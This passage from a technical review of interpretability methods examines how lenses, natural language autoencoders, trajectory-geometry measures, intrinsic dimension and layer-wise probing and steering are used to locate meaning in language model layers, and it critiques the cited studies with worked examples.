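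On GPT-2, the J-lens also gave lower probabilities to the tokens one to five places further ahead. This result is harder to dismiss because the J-lens should anticipate those tokens. Part of the gap may come from calibration, since the J-lens isn't trained to produce realistic probabilities. The J-lens may also work less well in small models such as GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, and the logit lens is unusually effective on GPT-2.

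In the replication, leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text when fitting the J-lens improved its typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, possibly because the massive activations at the start of a text distort the average. When the tester kept only the largest 1 percent of the numbers in $J_\ell$, the lens came out ahead at 7 of 11 layers, but its top choices across 60 prompts were just nine filler tokens. Common tokens are often correct, so a good rank doesn't show that a lens is decoding information from the layer.

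Other attempts have succeeded, including one by the outside reviewer's team, which reproduced the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts, leaving out the first four tokens of each. The team also noticed Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" where the kind of text was unclear, such as at a line break after what had looked like prose. Words like "song" or "poem" followed soon after. These tokens may reflect the model working out how to read an ambiguous line, though the team calls the result preliminary. The reviewer considers the lens more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. Ready-made J-lenses for open models are available on the website Neuronpedia.

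### Whether multilingual models pass through English

Lens readings of intermediate layers started a long debate about multilingual models. In 2024 Wendler and colleagues reported that models given text in other languages represent its content in English in these layers. The J-lens gives similar readings. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small), it answered 大 (big), and the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer in the intermediate layers.

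Later studies report intermediate forms other than English. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues on Japanese models, whose intermediate language switches between English and Japanese depending on the output language. It also cites a study by Saji and colleagues in which models translating into non-Latin scripts pass through a romanised form of the target word, spelled in Latin letters.

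Gurgurov and colleagues extended this to transliteration, where the model rewrites a word in another script without translating it. Llama-2-13B had to write the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Between layers 20 and 40, the logit lens showed the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va", which spell the Malayalam word "kaduva" in Latin letters. Similar pieces appeared in the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B for all five target scripts. The intermediate form was Malayalam, not English, so the model may favour the Latin alphabet as much as the English language. However, transliteration tests spelling, so these results give little evidence about how a model represents meaning.

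Even a clear English readout doesn't show that the hidden state is in English. Suppose the state contains only the concept "large size", with a strength of 10, and no information about language. If the unembedding vector for "big" has a component of 1.0 along that concept and the vector for 大 has 0.8, their scores are 10 and 8. After the softmax, "big" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as 大. The outside reviewer similarly suggested that English tokens might have longer unembedding vectors, which would put them at the top of the J-lens list more often.

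Changing the vector only partly tests whether the model uses something specific to English. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", the Chinese answer changed to 长 (long), so the model does use those directions. But if "big" and 大 share most of their direction, the swap mainly replaces one concept with another. A stronger test would remove the component that the two words share and swap only the part specific to English. If the Chinese answer still changed, the model would be using that part.

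The evidence supports the idea that several languages share a representation, which in many models lies closer to English words than to words in other languages. Whether these models "think in English" depends on how much of that closeness comes from the unembedding matrix. Scores such as Information Imbalance avoid this problem because they don't decode representations into tokens, but for the same reason they can't identify an intermediate language.

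### What a list of tokens leaves out

These lenses can only show single tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Photosynthesis" spans several tokens, so the J-lens has no vector for it. Newer tokenisers often split characters in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, into bytes, so the logit lens returns unreadable fragments where it would return a whole word in English. A study that counts readable words will therefore find more English than Hindi, even if a layer represents both equally well.

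Gurnee and colleagues built replacement vectors for about 12,700 common words by averaging hidden states from passages in which each word was about to appear. These vectors can identify longer words, but they share some of the tuned lens's weaknesses because they also reflect whatever tends to accompany each word.

A list of tokens also does not show how the words relate to each other. A readout of "dog", "bites" and "man" is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so a lens cannot show whether a layer distinguishes the two sentences. Averaging fixed word vectors has the same defect.

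Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, replaced the vocabulary with words in context. They ran about three million image captions through a language model, stored the hidden state of each token at several layers, and described a new vector by its nearest neighbours in that collection. A vector might match "stories" in "building with many stories", where the context shows that the word means floors.

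The researchers applied this method to image tokens, the vectors through which a language model receives a picture. Across 15 models, GPT-5 judged 68 percent of these tokens interpretable with the new method and 24 percent with the logit lens. The new method found most tokens interpretable at every layer, while the logit lens found few in the early layers. The vectors from these early layers were most similar to text from the model's middle layers, so comparing them with the output vocabulary missed the meaning they carried.

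Image tokens enter the model in an unusual way, so text tokens may behave differently. Using captions also introduces a bias, because captions are about visible things and all vectors matched to them will tend to be described as something visible. Still, the comparison shows that a curve of "readable" layers can change shape when only the reference vectors change.

### Natural language autoencoders

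A natural language autoencoder describes a hidden state in full sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two language models. The verbalizer receives one hidden state in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to recover the original vector. Training reduces the error

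$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\ell - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h_\ell),$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction.

Quality is the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error with that of always guessing the average vector $\bar{h}_\ell$:

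$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\ell - \bar{h}_\ell\rVert^2}$$

Both models start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The figures of 60 to 80 percent don't measure how much of a vector's information the descriptions contain, because the reconstructor is itself a language model and can fill in what usually accompanies a topic. If a description mentions a children's rhyme, the reconstructor can supply the features that such rhymes share, even if the text doesn't list them. The remaining 20 to 40 percent of the variance may include the details that distinguish sentences on the same topic.

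The descriptions contain invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the specifics are wrong, and that claims repeated over several adjacent tokens are more likely to be true. Neighbouring hidden states draw on nearly the same context, so a detail the context supports should recur, while a random invention should not. Repetition is weaker evidence if the verbalizer makes the same mistake whenever a topic comes up.

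In some cases, independent evidence supports the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model began writing in it, even though the prompts did not. These references led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

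Each pair of models works at a single layer, usually in the middle or later part of the network. In a test with a rhyming couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and used the edited version to steer the model, which worked about half the time. They suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer from the one they could read. Following the plan through the network would require a new pair for every layer, and some of the differences between the descriptions would then come from the pairs rather than from the network.

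## The path of a representation through the layers

A path is the list of a text's vectors in layer order, $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L$, starting from the embedding. Researchers measure how long the path is, how sharply it bends, and whether the paths of related inputs converge. These measurements don't require training a probe or decoding the vectors into vocabulary tokens. The step from one layer to the next is $v_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$. For a single token, this step is what layer $\ell$ added to the residual stream.

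Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, use four main measures:

$$\text{length} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert v_\ell \rVert, \qquad \text{turning angle}_\ell = \arccos \frac{v_\ell \cdot v_{\ell+1}}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert\,\lVert v_{\ell+1} \rVert},$$

$$\text{adjacent similarity}_\ell = \cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1}), \qquad \text{convergence}_\ell = D_{\text{between}}(\ell) - D_{\text{within}}(\ell).$$

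A path from (1, 0) to (2, 0) to (2, 1) has a length of 2, one 90° turn, and cosine similarities of 1 and 0.89 between adjacent points. Convergence applies to a group of related inputs, such as prompts about animals. $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between two members of the group, and $D_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance from a member to an input outside it. A positive convergence value means that the group has drawn together.

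Many papers call the turning angle "curvature", but the word can also refer to the angle between successive tokens within one layer, as in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026).

### What averaging does to a path

Suppose one token moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and another from (0, 0) to (−1, 0). Each travels a distance of 1, but their average stays at (0, 0). In general, for $T$ tokens,

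$$\sum_{\ell} \Big\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} v_{\ell,t} \Big\rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{\ell} \lVert v_{\ell,t} \rVert.$$

The averaged path is never longer than the average length of the individual tokens' paths. This follows from the triangle inequality, because each step of the averaged path is the mean of the tokens' steps. The two lengths are equal only if, at each layer, all the tokens that move do so in the same direction. A short averaged path can therefore mean that the layers change the representations little, or that they move different tokens in different directions.

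The average of several tokens' paths can turn by a different angle than any of the individual paths. If one token steps by (1, 1) and then (1, −1), and another by (1, −1) and then (1, 1), both turn by 90° but their average path is straight. Averaging can also create a bend. If one token steps by (3, 0) and then (1, 0), and another by (0, 1) and then (0, 3), both go straight but their average path turns by about 53°.

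Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, measured single-token paths in twelve BERT-type encoders, using one noun or verb from each of 100 sentences. About four fifths of the 16,200 turning angles were between 80° and 100°, close to the right angle expected between random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. They also divided each path's length by the straight-line distance between its ends. For $L$ equal steps at right angles to one another, this ratio is $\sqrt{L}$, or about 3.5 for 12 layers. The smaller BERT had a ratio of 5.29, compared with 3.42 for paths with the same step lengths but random directions.

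A ratio above the random value means that some steps undo earlier ones. In the larger BERT, the ratio was 10.07 against a random value of 4.72. Its adjacent steps were more often aligned than opposed, so the undoing must happen between layers that are further apart. Massive activations that a late layer cancels would have this effect. Di Sipio and colleagues interpret the bends as evidence that the representation space is curved, but a path can also bend in flat space.

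The shape of a token's path also depends on the token's position in its sentence. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) found that when Qwen3-4B processed English stories, paths through the layers were straightest at the last word of a sentence. A study that uses the last token of complete sentences will therefore tend to find straighter paths than one that cuts texts off at arbitrary points.

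In *RDP LoRA*, Çelebi, Asker and colleagues (2026) average the tokens' hidden states at each layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, weighting each token by the attention it receives from the last token, instead of using mean pooling or the last token alone. They average the resulting paths over all the texts in the dataset, and a curve-simplification algorithm picks the layers where the averaged path changes direction most. Fine-tuning 13 layers chosen with its help raised accuracy on mathematics questions from 74.25 to 81.67 percent, compared with 79.32 for fine-tuning all 36 layers and 75.56 for 13 random ones.

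The selected layers may be useful for fine-tuning without being the ones that process meaning. Averaging over texts removes most of what distinguishes one text from another. Weighting by attention also favours the first token, since that token is an attention sink, so the path may mostly show where that token's massive activations appear and disappear.

### Curvature and convergence in 150 prompts

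A June 2026 study by Pandey and colleagues covers three causal models with at most 1.5 billion parameters each. Its 150 prompts fall into five groups of 30: semantic categories (animals, vehicles and emotions), small changes in wording, analogies, multi-step reasoning, and ambiguous words in two contexts.

| | GPT-2 Small | TinyLlama-1.1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest convergence index | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
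| The same with random category labels | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mean turning angle, reasoning | 45° | 48° | 41° |
| Mean turning angle, changes of wording | 18° | 17° | 15° |
| Growth in distance between two senses of a word | 5.6× | 4.9× | 5.1× |

Convergence was near zero in early layers and rose from about the middle of the network. Turning angles were largest at relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.45. Pandey and colleagues suggest that these angles reflect how much computation a task requires. In untrained models, the turning angles for the groups of prompts differed by less than 3°.

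The controls support a weaker conclusion than this. The random-label control shows that the categories matter, but prompts about emotions may differ from prompts about animals in wording or grammar as well as meaning. Another control shuffles the layers, which would remove a trend over depth whatever its cause. The untrained models show that the difference in turning angles depends on training, but not that difficulty causes it. Reasoning prompts presumably also differ in length and vocabulary from prompts with small changes of wording. The results of He and colleagues also count against a general link between bending and difficulty, since human readers slowed down at the ends of sentences, where the model's paths were straightest.

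Pandey and colleagues also compute the vectors differently across prompts. They average over all tokens for most prompts, but for single-word concepts such as "cat" they take the hidden state at the word's final token. If the wording group contains more of these single-token vectors, the pooling differs between the groups they compare. This should work against their path-length finding, because averaging tends to shorten paths and the reasoning prompts still had longer ones. It could bias the turning angles in either direction. If a one-word prompt has no start token, "cat" is also in first position, where massive activations could dominate its path.

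Averaging may partly explain why the reasoning prompts turn so much less than Di Sipio and colleagues' single tokens, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation. Suppose each step combines a part that all tokens share, which keeps its direction from layer to layer, with a random part specific to the token. If single tokens turn by 80°, the average of ten tokens turns by about 47°. An average turn of 16°, as for changes of wording, would require single tokens to turn by only about 45°. Causal models may also differ from encoders in this respect.

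The turning angles and the similarities between adjacent layers reported for GPT-2 are also hard to reconcile. A point moving along a straight line rotates by less than 180° as seen from the origin, and each bend in the path can add at most its own angle. For changes of wording, the 11 turning angles add up to about 195°, so the hidden state can rotate by at most 375° in total. The reported similarities are 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the network, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle and 0.60 to 0.70 at the end. Even the top of each range implies a total rotation of about 500°. Both results can hold only if the similarities for the wording prompts are much higher than these.

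The evidence on ambiguous words is the weakest. It comes from 15 pairs, such as "river bank" and "savings bank". In GPT-2, the distance between the two vectors grew from 0.11 at the input to 0.67 at the last layer, with the growth starting at a relative depth of about 0.22. The ratio of these distances is unstable because the starting value is so small. If "bank" is at the same position in both contexts and the researchers used only that token, the starting distance should be exactly zero. The graph's caption also refers to "mock data" and gives a ratio of 6.5 instead of 5.6, so the measurement needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

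### Vectors that grow with depth

A vector that moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0) to (4, 0) has a path of length 3 but never changes direction. Hidden states also tend to get longer from layer to layer. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that they grow by a factor of 4.3 across the analysed layers of GPT-2 Small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the sum after $L$ layers has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$.

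Pandey and colleagues scale hidden states to length 1 before computing convergence, so growth in vector length can't produce the convergence result. They describe no such scaling for path length, so path length can increase even if the vectors get longer without changing direction. Turning angles stay the same if all the vectors in a path are multiplied by the same number, but can change if each layer is rescaled by a different number.

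Growth in the hidden state's length also affects the similarity between adjacent layers. If the state starts at zero and each layer adds a step of equal length at right angles to all earlier steps, the similarity between layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$ is $\sqrt{\ell/(\ell+1)}$. It rises from 0.71 after one step to 0.96 after eleven, even though every layer changes the state by the same amount. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes the same effect in Llama 3.1 70B, where the hidden state's direction is harder to change in later layers because the state has already grown long. Pandey and colleagues use adjacent similarity to divide the network into phases of encoding (low similarity), elaboration (high) and output preparation (slightly lower). Growth alone could explain the rise from the first phase to the second, but not the later drop.

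Adding up the angles between adjacent hidden states avoids this dependence on vector length. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) calls the sum cumulative rotation and finds that in standard models it grows more slowly than the number of layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) notes that some newer designs limit vector length by changing how layers add to the residual stream. Raw path lengths may therefore not be comparable between architectures.

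### Following a whole collection of texts

*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, May 2026) applied the idea of a path to whole collections of texts instead of single inputs. The study used texts from 30 tasks in MTEB, a benchmark for embeddings, to compare 6 base language models with 25 embedding models, which are trained to turn texts into useful vectors. Of the embedding models, 13 were encoders and 12 were decoders, which are built on causal language models. For each text and layer, the researchers pooled the hidden states by the rule recommended for that model, where one existed, so differences between types of model may partly reflect differences in pooling.

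Their three families of measures track different kinds of change:

- "Frenet" follows the main directions in which the texts vary. At each layer it keeps the top $r$ directions, where $r$ is the number needed to explain 95 percent of the variance at the last layer. The distance between two layers is $d = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_r^2}$, where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets of directions. The distance between adjacent layers is the "speed".
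- The Neighborhood Retention Score takes each text's 20 nearest neighbours at two adjacent layers, and divides the number in both lists by the number in either.
- Graph Filtration Mutual Information links nearby texts into groups at each layer, and measures how well those groups match the groups at the last layer. It repeats this with stricter and looser definitions of "nearby".

Neighbourhood stability was higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third, by an average of 0.144 in decoder embedding models, 0.121 in base models and 0.015 in encoders. The path of main directions bent most at an average relative depth of 0.56 in encoders, 0.89 in decoders and 0.78 in base models. But the encoders ranged from 0.08 to 0.99, so their average describes few of them well. Eight of the twelve decoders are versions of Mistral-7B and bend most at about 0.87, almost the same depth as the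 original model (0.86). This similarity may show only that fine-tuning doesn't move the point where the path bends most.

The bending measure also depends strongly on speed. For the representations at three successive layers, it is four times the area of the triangle they form, divided by the product of the triangle's three sides. Doubling all the distances halves the measure without changing the triangle's shape, and when the three sides are equal, the measure is $\sqrt{3}$ divided by the speed. The product of a model's average speed and average bending is between about 1.6 and 2.1 in nearly every case, although speed varies sevenfold. Jiang and colleagues report that embedding models bend more on classification tasks and move faster on retrieval tasks. The product is about 1.7 on both kinds of task, for both encoders and decoders, so the two findings probably reflect the same difference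 in scale.

All three families helped predict, without labels, which embedding models perform well. The best predictor was the Frenet distance between the first and last layers, whose rank correlation with benchmark scores averaged 0.64. But the maximum of this distance grows with $\sqrt{r}$, so a model can have a large distance because its last layer uses many directions rather than because its representations have moved far.

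Jiang and colleagues also tested whether layers that change the representation little are dispensable, by removing layers from five models on three tasks. When they removed 20 percent of the layers they had not protected, performance fell by an average of 12.1 percent if they chose the layers at random and 21.3 percent if they chose those with the least Frenet movement. A layer that makes a small change can therefore evidently matter a great deal to the output. The loss was only 6.1 percent when they chose layers whose groups already matched the last layer.

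### Intrinsic dimension and the high-dimensional phase

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is how many numbers are needed to locate each point within the set. Points along a spiral staircase's handrail have three coordinates, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the rail is enough to locate each one. Similarly, locating the hidden states of many texts at one layer may take far fewer numbers than the 4,096 that each state contains.

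Researchers estimate this from distances between neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a radius $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$. The distances from a point to its $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours therefore satisfy

$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}.$$

The ratio is 2 in one dimension and about 1.07 in ten. Doubling the length of every vector doesn't change it, so the growth in vector length with depth doesn't by itself affect the estimate.

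In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) estimated the intrinsic dimension of last-token representations at every layer of five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 20-token passages from three text collections. In four models, the dimension rose from about layer 6 or 7 to a peak and had mostly fallen again by layer 20 of 32. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, it was high from about layer 17 to layer 23. The dimension was only in the tens even at its peak.

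Several results connect this peak to language processing. Shuffling the words of the text collections made it much lower, and untrained models did not have it. Probes for sentence length and for particular words became less accurate as the dimension rose. Probes for swapped words, reversed clauses and out-of-place nouns or verbs reached or approached their best accuracy while the dimension was high, and mostly kept it afterwards. Nearest neighbours at the peak predicted neighbours at the input poorly, but predicted neighbours at the peaks of other models well.

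Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models first complete a full analysis of the input in this phase. The probes support a change from surface features to more abstract ones, though a peak in dimension doesn't show which features are responsible. Next-word prediction was also better when the peak came earlier (rank correlation 0.65 between onset and prediction error). This correlation is based on 15 data points from only five models, so it may not hold more widely.

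In an earlier study, Valeriani and colleagues instead located semantic information in low-dimensional layers between two peaks in dimensionality. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because the earlier study averaged over tokens. Applying both studies' pooling methods to the same texts would test this.

Later work has reproduced the rise and fall. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) finds peaks of about 19 to 22 dimensions in six small models, although their vectors contain 768 to 2,048 numbers. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) extends the result to speech models and links the peak layers to the prediction of brain activity.

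Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, tested whether the phase involves sentence structure. They confirmed the peak in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, then compared sentences that differ only in their conjunctions. The clauses in "Quinn is rejoicing and Mary is screaming and the driver is faltering" are side by side, and replacing each "and" with "that" nests them. With four clauses, the nested sentences had a higher intrinsic dimension, and in five of the six models this difference first appeared at or just before the peak. With two clauses, there was little or no difference.

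In four of the six models, removing a single layer changed the next-word prediction for nested sentences especially often when that layer was in the high-dimensional phase. This is causal evidence that those layers matter for nested sentences, but it doesn't show that their high dimension is the reason.

Other comparisons gave different profiles. Sentences with a clause in the middle, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", had a higher dimension than sentences with the clause at the end, such as "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", but mostly before the peak. After the peak, the order reversed in four models. Baroni and colleagues measured the dimension at the end of each sentence, and suggest that the order reversed because only the second type ends inside a nested clause. The dimension also rose with the length of the input, which makes absolute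 values hard to compare between datasets.

Abstraction can occur without a rise in dimension. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) used sequences of symbols that follow patterns such as AABA or ABBA. In the middle layers, the intrinsic dimension fell while probes trained on one set of symbols became better at recognising the same patterns in another. The type of input may explain the difference. Little variation remains in these sequences once a model abstracts away the particular symbols, whereas ordinary sentences on many subjects still differ in many ways after it abstracts away their exact words.

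## What "semantic depth" means and when a layer curve supports it

Researchers who say that a model represents meaning at a certain depth may be referring to any of four quantities:

- **Similarity depth** is the layer where matched pairs, such as translations, have the most similar vectors.
- **Probe depth** is the layer where a probe first succeeds, or does best, at reading some aspect of meaning.
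- **Transfer depth** is the layer whose vectors work best as input for other tasks, such as search or classification.
- **Intervention depth** is the layer where changing a hidden state most affects how the model handles meaning.

The four can differ because a probe can rely on a small part of a hidden state, while a similarity score is computed from the whole state, and an intervention works only if later layers respond to it.

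Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, found a case where probing and steering worked best at different layers. They studied emotion in three models that accept text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose layers run from 0 to 27, probes trained on sounds and images recognised emotion in text best at layer 27. The researchers then steered the model by adding a direction to its hidden states while it wrote. They based this direction on the average difference between joyful and neutral inputs. Steering worked best at layer 20. At layer 27, it raised an outside classifier's probability of joy by only 0.02, the same as a random direction did.

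The paper's 26-fold gap compares steering four earlier layers together, which raised the probability by 0.55, with steering layer 27 alone. Steering layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, with a confidence interval that just includes zero, so the gap between single layers is closer to sevenfold and less certain. Across the three models, the best layer for steering was between relative depths of 0.48 and 0.74, while the best layer for probing was between 0.29 and 1. In one model, the best layer for probing came before the best layer for steering, so no fixed correction converts one depth into the other.

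The depth at which steering works also depends on the behaviour measured. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered one-word answers, such as the day that follows Wednesday. In Gemma-2-2B, this worked only in late layers, around layer 22 of 26, and had no effect in the middle layers. To alter a one-word answer, the change must line up with the output vocabulary immediately, whereas an emotional tone can build up over the 80 tokens that Wang, Dang and colleagues let their models write.

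Most claims about semantic depth start from a similarity or probe curve that peaks in the middle of the network and conclude that the middle layers process meaning. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The score tracks meaning.
2. The peak does not come from the chosen tokens or pooling rule.
3. Scores from different layers are comparable.
4. The peak marks where the model computes meaning, and not only where meaning is easiest to read.
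5. The result holds for other models and for generated text.

### Does the score track meaning?

Pictures paired with captions give the best evidence that it does, although a shared topic can still raise the score.

A signal can also be very consistent and still track the wrong property. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (October 2026) looked for a direction that separates correct answers from incorrect ones, using the hidden state of the last token of a question-and-answer text. They tested two directions in three small models. The first was the average difference between a question with its correct answer and the same question with no answer. The second was the average difference between correct and incorrect answers. The first was three to five times as consistent across questions, but it mostly indicated that an answer was present, and it picked the correct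 answer only 26 to 35 percent of the time. The second picked the correct answer 45 to 67 percent of the time.

Brain recordings provide a way to compare layers without matched sentences. Volunteers listen to a story in a scanner, researchers give a language model the same story, and a linear regression predicts the brain activity from one layer's hidden states. The layer's score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 such studies from 2023 to 2025 and concludes that they support an advantage for intermediate layers.

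*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (ICML 2026) gives more precise depths. It uses brain scans of three people who each heard about 20 hours of podcasts, and recordings from electrodes in nine others. In six language models, the layer that best predicted brain activity lay at 40 to 70 percent of the network's depth. Next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer, so it can't explain the peak in the middle. A layer's intrinsic dimension matched the pattern better, with a rank correlation of 0.88 with how well the layer predicted the scans.

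That correlation may arise because high-dimensional layers represent more of what the brain represents, or only because they give the regression more dimensions to fit with. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study by Lin and colleagues that supports the second explanation. When the study compared trained models with untrained ones whose vectors were the same length, the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Lin and colleagues compared models, not layers, but the same control would be useful for a layer curve.

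Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating meaning in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*. They used brain scans of 17 people who saw 180 concepts, each presented in sentences, pictures and clouds of related words. Some parts of the brain responded consistently to a concept in all three forms. The 15 models predicted activity better in these parts, even where the response to language was weak. This suggests that the hidden states represent concepts as well as wording. The study provides little evidence about depth, because the researchers tried every layer with both last-token and mean pooling and reported only the best combination.

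### Does the peak come from the tokens or the pooling?

The ICML study used last-token representations throughout, so averaging across tokens can't have produced its mid-depth peak. The curves for translations in DeepSeek-V3 also reached their best values in central layers under all three pooling rules. But in the "white bear" experiment, using the last token and using the average led to opposite conclusions about whether a forbidden concept faded.

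Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, show why position matters so much. They gave Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, prompts that asked it to translate single words. One prompt asked for the Italian word for "book" and another for the Chinese word for "lemon". They copied the hidden state of the final token from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. The result depended on the layer:

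| Layer of the copied state | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 16 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

At the final token, the output language was therefore in place by about layer 12 and the concept by about layer 16. In a further experiment, changing the hidden states at the word to be translated, from a given layer onwards, affected the concept only if the change began before layer 16. By then, the model had apparently moved the relevant information to the final token.

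The same concept therefore mattered early at one position and late at another. Pooling only the word's tokens will include late hidden states that no longer affect the translation. Using only the final token will show nothing about the concept in the early layers, even though the model has already begun to process it at other positions. The concept and the language also don't always enter in the same order. Dumas and colleagues cite work by Fierro and colleagues on recalling facts, in which the order was reversed.

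### Are the layers comparable?

Scores can differ between layers because of differences in meaning, but also because of anisotropy, vector length or massive activations. Using shuffled pairs as a baseline at every layer corrects for part of this. Comparing layers of different models also assumes that the same relative depth corresponds to roughly the same stage of processing.

Csordás, Manning and Potts tested this assumption in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. They trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a deep Qwen model from those of a shallower one. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so the deeper model seems to spread similar computation over more layers. This supports comparing layers by relative depth within a model family, but gives less reason to trust such comparisons between families.

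A layer curve may also be too flat near its peak to show clearly which layer is best. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated their experiments on truthfulness and sentiment at other depths, the layer they had originally chosen was within 0.006 AUROC of the best one in every case. For truthfulness in Qwen, the original layer scored 0.961 and the best scored 0.967. Reporting only the best layer hides how small these differences are.

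The October study of answer correctness found that the best depth was about 65 to 70 percent of the way through a model. Armstrong and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and chose each model's layer on separate validation questions. The best depth was 65 percent for two models, 70 percent for two others and 60 percent for Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers interpret this as a general transition from syntax to meaning.

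The evidence for a general transition is weaker than the agreement suggests. The researchers tested only depths from 0.60 to 0.90, so they could not have found an earlier peak. The best depth for Llama-3.2-1B was the lowest one tested, although the model chose the correct answer more often at 0.75 (53.2 percent) than at 0.60 (44.7 percent). The model has only 16 layers, so measurements on it can't distinguish depths less than 6 percentage points apart.

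Correctness is also narrower than meaning, since a false answer is as meaningful as a true one. In two models, the directions for three kinds of correctness (scientific reasoning, school biology and resistance to common misconceptions) were nearly orthogonal, so a depth found for one may not apply to the others.

### Easiest to read or first computed?

Suppose the hidden state for each sentence is $m + n$, where $m$ is its meaning, with length 1, and $n$ is unrelated information of length $\sigma$. If the unrelated parts are at right angles to each other and to $m$, a sentence and its translation have a cosine similarity of

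$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ falls from 2 to 1 in the middle of the network and then returns to 2, the similarity rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and falls back to 0.2. The curve peaks even though $m$ is the same at every layer and the middle layers have computed nothing about meaning.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, explain their results on transfer depth in a similar way. They tested the vectors from every layer on 32 English tasks from the MTEB benchmark, including classification, clustering and sentence similarity. The models included BERT, Pythia, Llama 3 and Mamba. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average gain was between 2 and 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

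The finding that some intermediate layer almost always scores best is less informative than it sounds. If the scores of Pythia-410M's 24 layers differed only by chance, a layer other than the last would still score best on 23 out of 24 tasks on average. The curves averaged over all 32 tasks, which also peaked at intermediate depths, are better evidence because a layer has to do well on many tasks to have the highest average.

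Skean and colleagues propose that intermediate layers strike a balance, keeping enough information while discarding noise, and that the last layer is too specialised in the model's training task. To measure how much a layer compresses a text, they use the entropy of its token vectors. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the eigenvalues of the table of dot products between tokens, this is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

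The entropy is high if the tokens point in many directions and low if a few directions dominate. It dropped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, stayed high in BERT and changed less in Mamba.

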